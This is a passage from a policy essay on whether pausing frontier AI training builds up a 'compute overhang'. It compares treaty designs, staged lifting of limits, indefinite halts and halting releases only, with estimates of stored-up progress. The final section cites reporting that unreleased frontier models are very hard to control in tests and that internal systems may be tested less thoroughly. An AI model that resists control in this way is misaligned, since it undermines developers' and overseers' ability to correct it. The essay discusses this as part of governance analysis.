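Karnofsky thought, with very low confidence, that an American law capping training runs at the level of the best existing models would probably be good, even if it did nothing about chips or methods. He guessed that a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. The order wouldn't restrict chips or methods either, so the backlog would grow in much the same way under both. But the law would have broad public support, would be meant to last until scientists could put a convincing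 limit on the risks, and would show other countries how seriously the United States took those risks.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that covers research too. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, research on better general-purpose training methods, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Companies could still run existing models.

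The treaty would let factories keep making AI chips under monitoring, but its governing council could limit yearly output to replacements and modest growth. The limit is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and quickly building superintelligence, which is the overhang worry applied to a single defector. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the chip industry, which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but thought the chips were too useful to give up.

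The next table again covers the developer who spends $500 million on a training run before a three-year ban and the same amount on another afterwards. In the second row, methods improve sixfold every two years instead of every year.

| What stops for three years | Equal-cost run afterwards, in old-style compute | Normal years of progress stored up |
|---|---|---|
| Large runs only | 715 times | 1.9 |
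| Large runs and half the progress in methods | 49 times | 1.1 |
| Large runs and all progress in methods | 3.3 times | 0.35 |
| Large runs, methods and chip improvement | no change | 0 |

These figures hold the budget fixed, so they leave out stockpiles. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, developers would have 27 times as much after three years, compared with 1.3 times as much if it grew by 10 per cent a year. So a halt that freezes chip designs but not chip production can still leave a large overhang.

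The best objection to a broad halt is that research is very hard to stop. Chip factories are easier to control because they are enormous and depend on a few suppliers, but about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed only modest computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so a ban might slow research a lot. But a single discovery can matter as much as years of ordinary work. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. Someone might also invent a different kind of AI that needs far less computing than current models.

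*The Closing Window* points out that if methods keep improving despite a ban on research, governments must keep lowering the limit on training runs to stop AI from advancing. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for international limits on AI computation, would give an agency the power to do this. Suppose the treaty's limit falls to a third of its previous level every year for five years, from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^21, just enough to offset better methods. AI doesn't advance, but if the treaty collapsed, developers could get 243 times as much out of the same computation as when it began. A strict limit on training combined with a leaky ban on research can therefore build up more overhang than a looser limit that lets developers use better methods as they find them.

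A broad halt may also be politically infeasible. A commenter on *We're Not Ready* argued that stopping hardware for more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia and badly damage TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The commenter expected the job losses and stock market fall to turn people against the halt. Another replied that this depends on the details of the policy. For example, a rule requiring built-in monitoring might help the current chip companies keep their lead. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist today. If governments would only ever adopt a narrow cap, the overhang argument applies to the pause that would actually happen, even if people campaigned for a broader one.

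The parallel argument for racing applies only to making training runs larger. Real races also speed up chip development and research, so they recover less of the lost time.

### Lifting limits in steps

Carlsmith prefers restraint in stages and thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the race carries on as before. Karnofsky's ideal pause would also end in steps. Governments would allow a small advance once its risk of catastrophe was negligible, then pause again, and this cycle could continue for decades.

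Lifting a pause in steps can prevent a sudden leap in capability without removing the backlog of unused improvements. In a normal year, growth in chips, methods and spending adds about 0.57 units on the capability scale used earlier. If all three keep growing through a three-year halt, a backlog of about 1.7 units builds up. If governments then let AI advance at 0.57 units a year, the backlog never shrinks, because new improvements arrive as fast as developers use old ones. To clear it in about seven and a half years, governments would have to allow 0.8 units a year, 40 per cent faster than normal.

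A limit that rises from the beginning has a similar problem. If it starts at the size of today's largest training run and doubles every year, while developers would otherwise increase their runs fivefold every year, then after three years they could carry out runs about 16 times as large as the limit allows.

The leap could therefore still happen if governments lost control halfway through. AI Impacts lists as one of the main uncertainties about overhang whether developers would suddenly escape their limits or governments would lift them gradually. Carlsmith would let regulators adjust their standards if unapproved projects started to catch up. That seems sensible, but it could turn a careful schedule into a rush just when the backlog is large.

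If governments can release a backlog slowly, the backlog does little harm, so developers gain little safety by racing to use it up. Someone who thinks governments will never have that much control won't accept this answer, and can without contradiction both fear the end of any pause and want to race.

### A halt with no end date

Computing power that nobody ever uses cannot cause a leap. Scher and colleagues set no date for their treaty to end and think it might last for decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work, among other conditions. People would then be better prepared for fast progress when the halt ended, whereas the ban in Heninger's thought experiment ends after five years whether or not anyone is ready.

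But a halt with no end date can still collapse. If it has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 65 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years. Scher and colleagues accept that world leaders may one day have to compare the danger of a secret project with that of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

A halt that eventually collapses can still be worthwhile. On the assumptions of this section's first table, if the chance of collapse is 10 per cent a year, the average gain is worth about 4.5 early years. Some halts would end at the worst time, but others would last long enough to make up for them. The average gain falls to zero only when the chance of collapse reaches about 30 per cent a year. Counting the harm from the size of the leap after a halt would lower this break-even chance, because the longest halts also build up the most overhang.

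The possibility of a lasting halt is a bigger problem for people who want to race. Using up an overhang early makes sense only if somebody will use it anyway. If governments might keep dangerous AI from being built until it is safe, racing gives up that chance.

### Halting releases but not training

A company can also stop releasing models while it keeps training new ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios news report, describes a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use. According to more than two dozen sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and very hard to control in tests. Some insiders think training should stop too.

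Withholding a finished model does not create a compute overhang, because the developer has already used the computing power. To people outside the company, though, a later release can feel like the sudden end of a pause. If a company withholds its models for two years while making normal progress internally, the public then gets about 1.1 units of progress at once, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. There is no uncertainty about whether progress will catch up, because the stronger model already exists.

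A halt on training at least delays dangerous AI, but a halt on releases alone may not. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Halting only releases could even speed up development, because chips that would have served customers could be used for research instead. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes companies' strong incentives to use their best models to design experiments, analyse results and write code. But a company with no new products to sell also has less money for its next training run.

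In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One said companies would train a large model, keep it to themselves and sell cheaper models that had learned from it. Others thought commercial pressure, leaks and boasting would spread the capabilities anyway.

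Safety researchers inside a company still see each model before the next one arrives, so they still get the gradual progress that Belrose wanted. But *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may test internal systems less thoroughly than public ones and learn what those systems can do only by using them. Outsiders can learn something about a model without access to it. When an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an unreleased version of Claude, outsiders learned that a model could do this.

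Someone who worries about the gap between internal and public models has a reason to want earlier releases, or more openness about what internal models can do. Faster training would widen the gap unless companies also released their models sooner, so this worry gives them no reason to want it.
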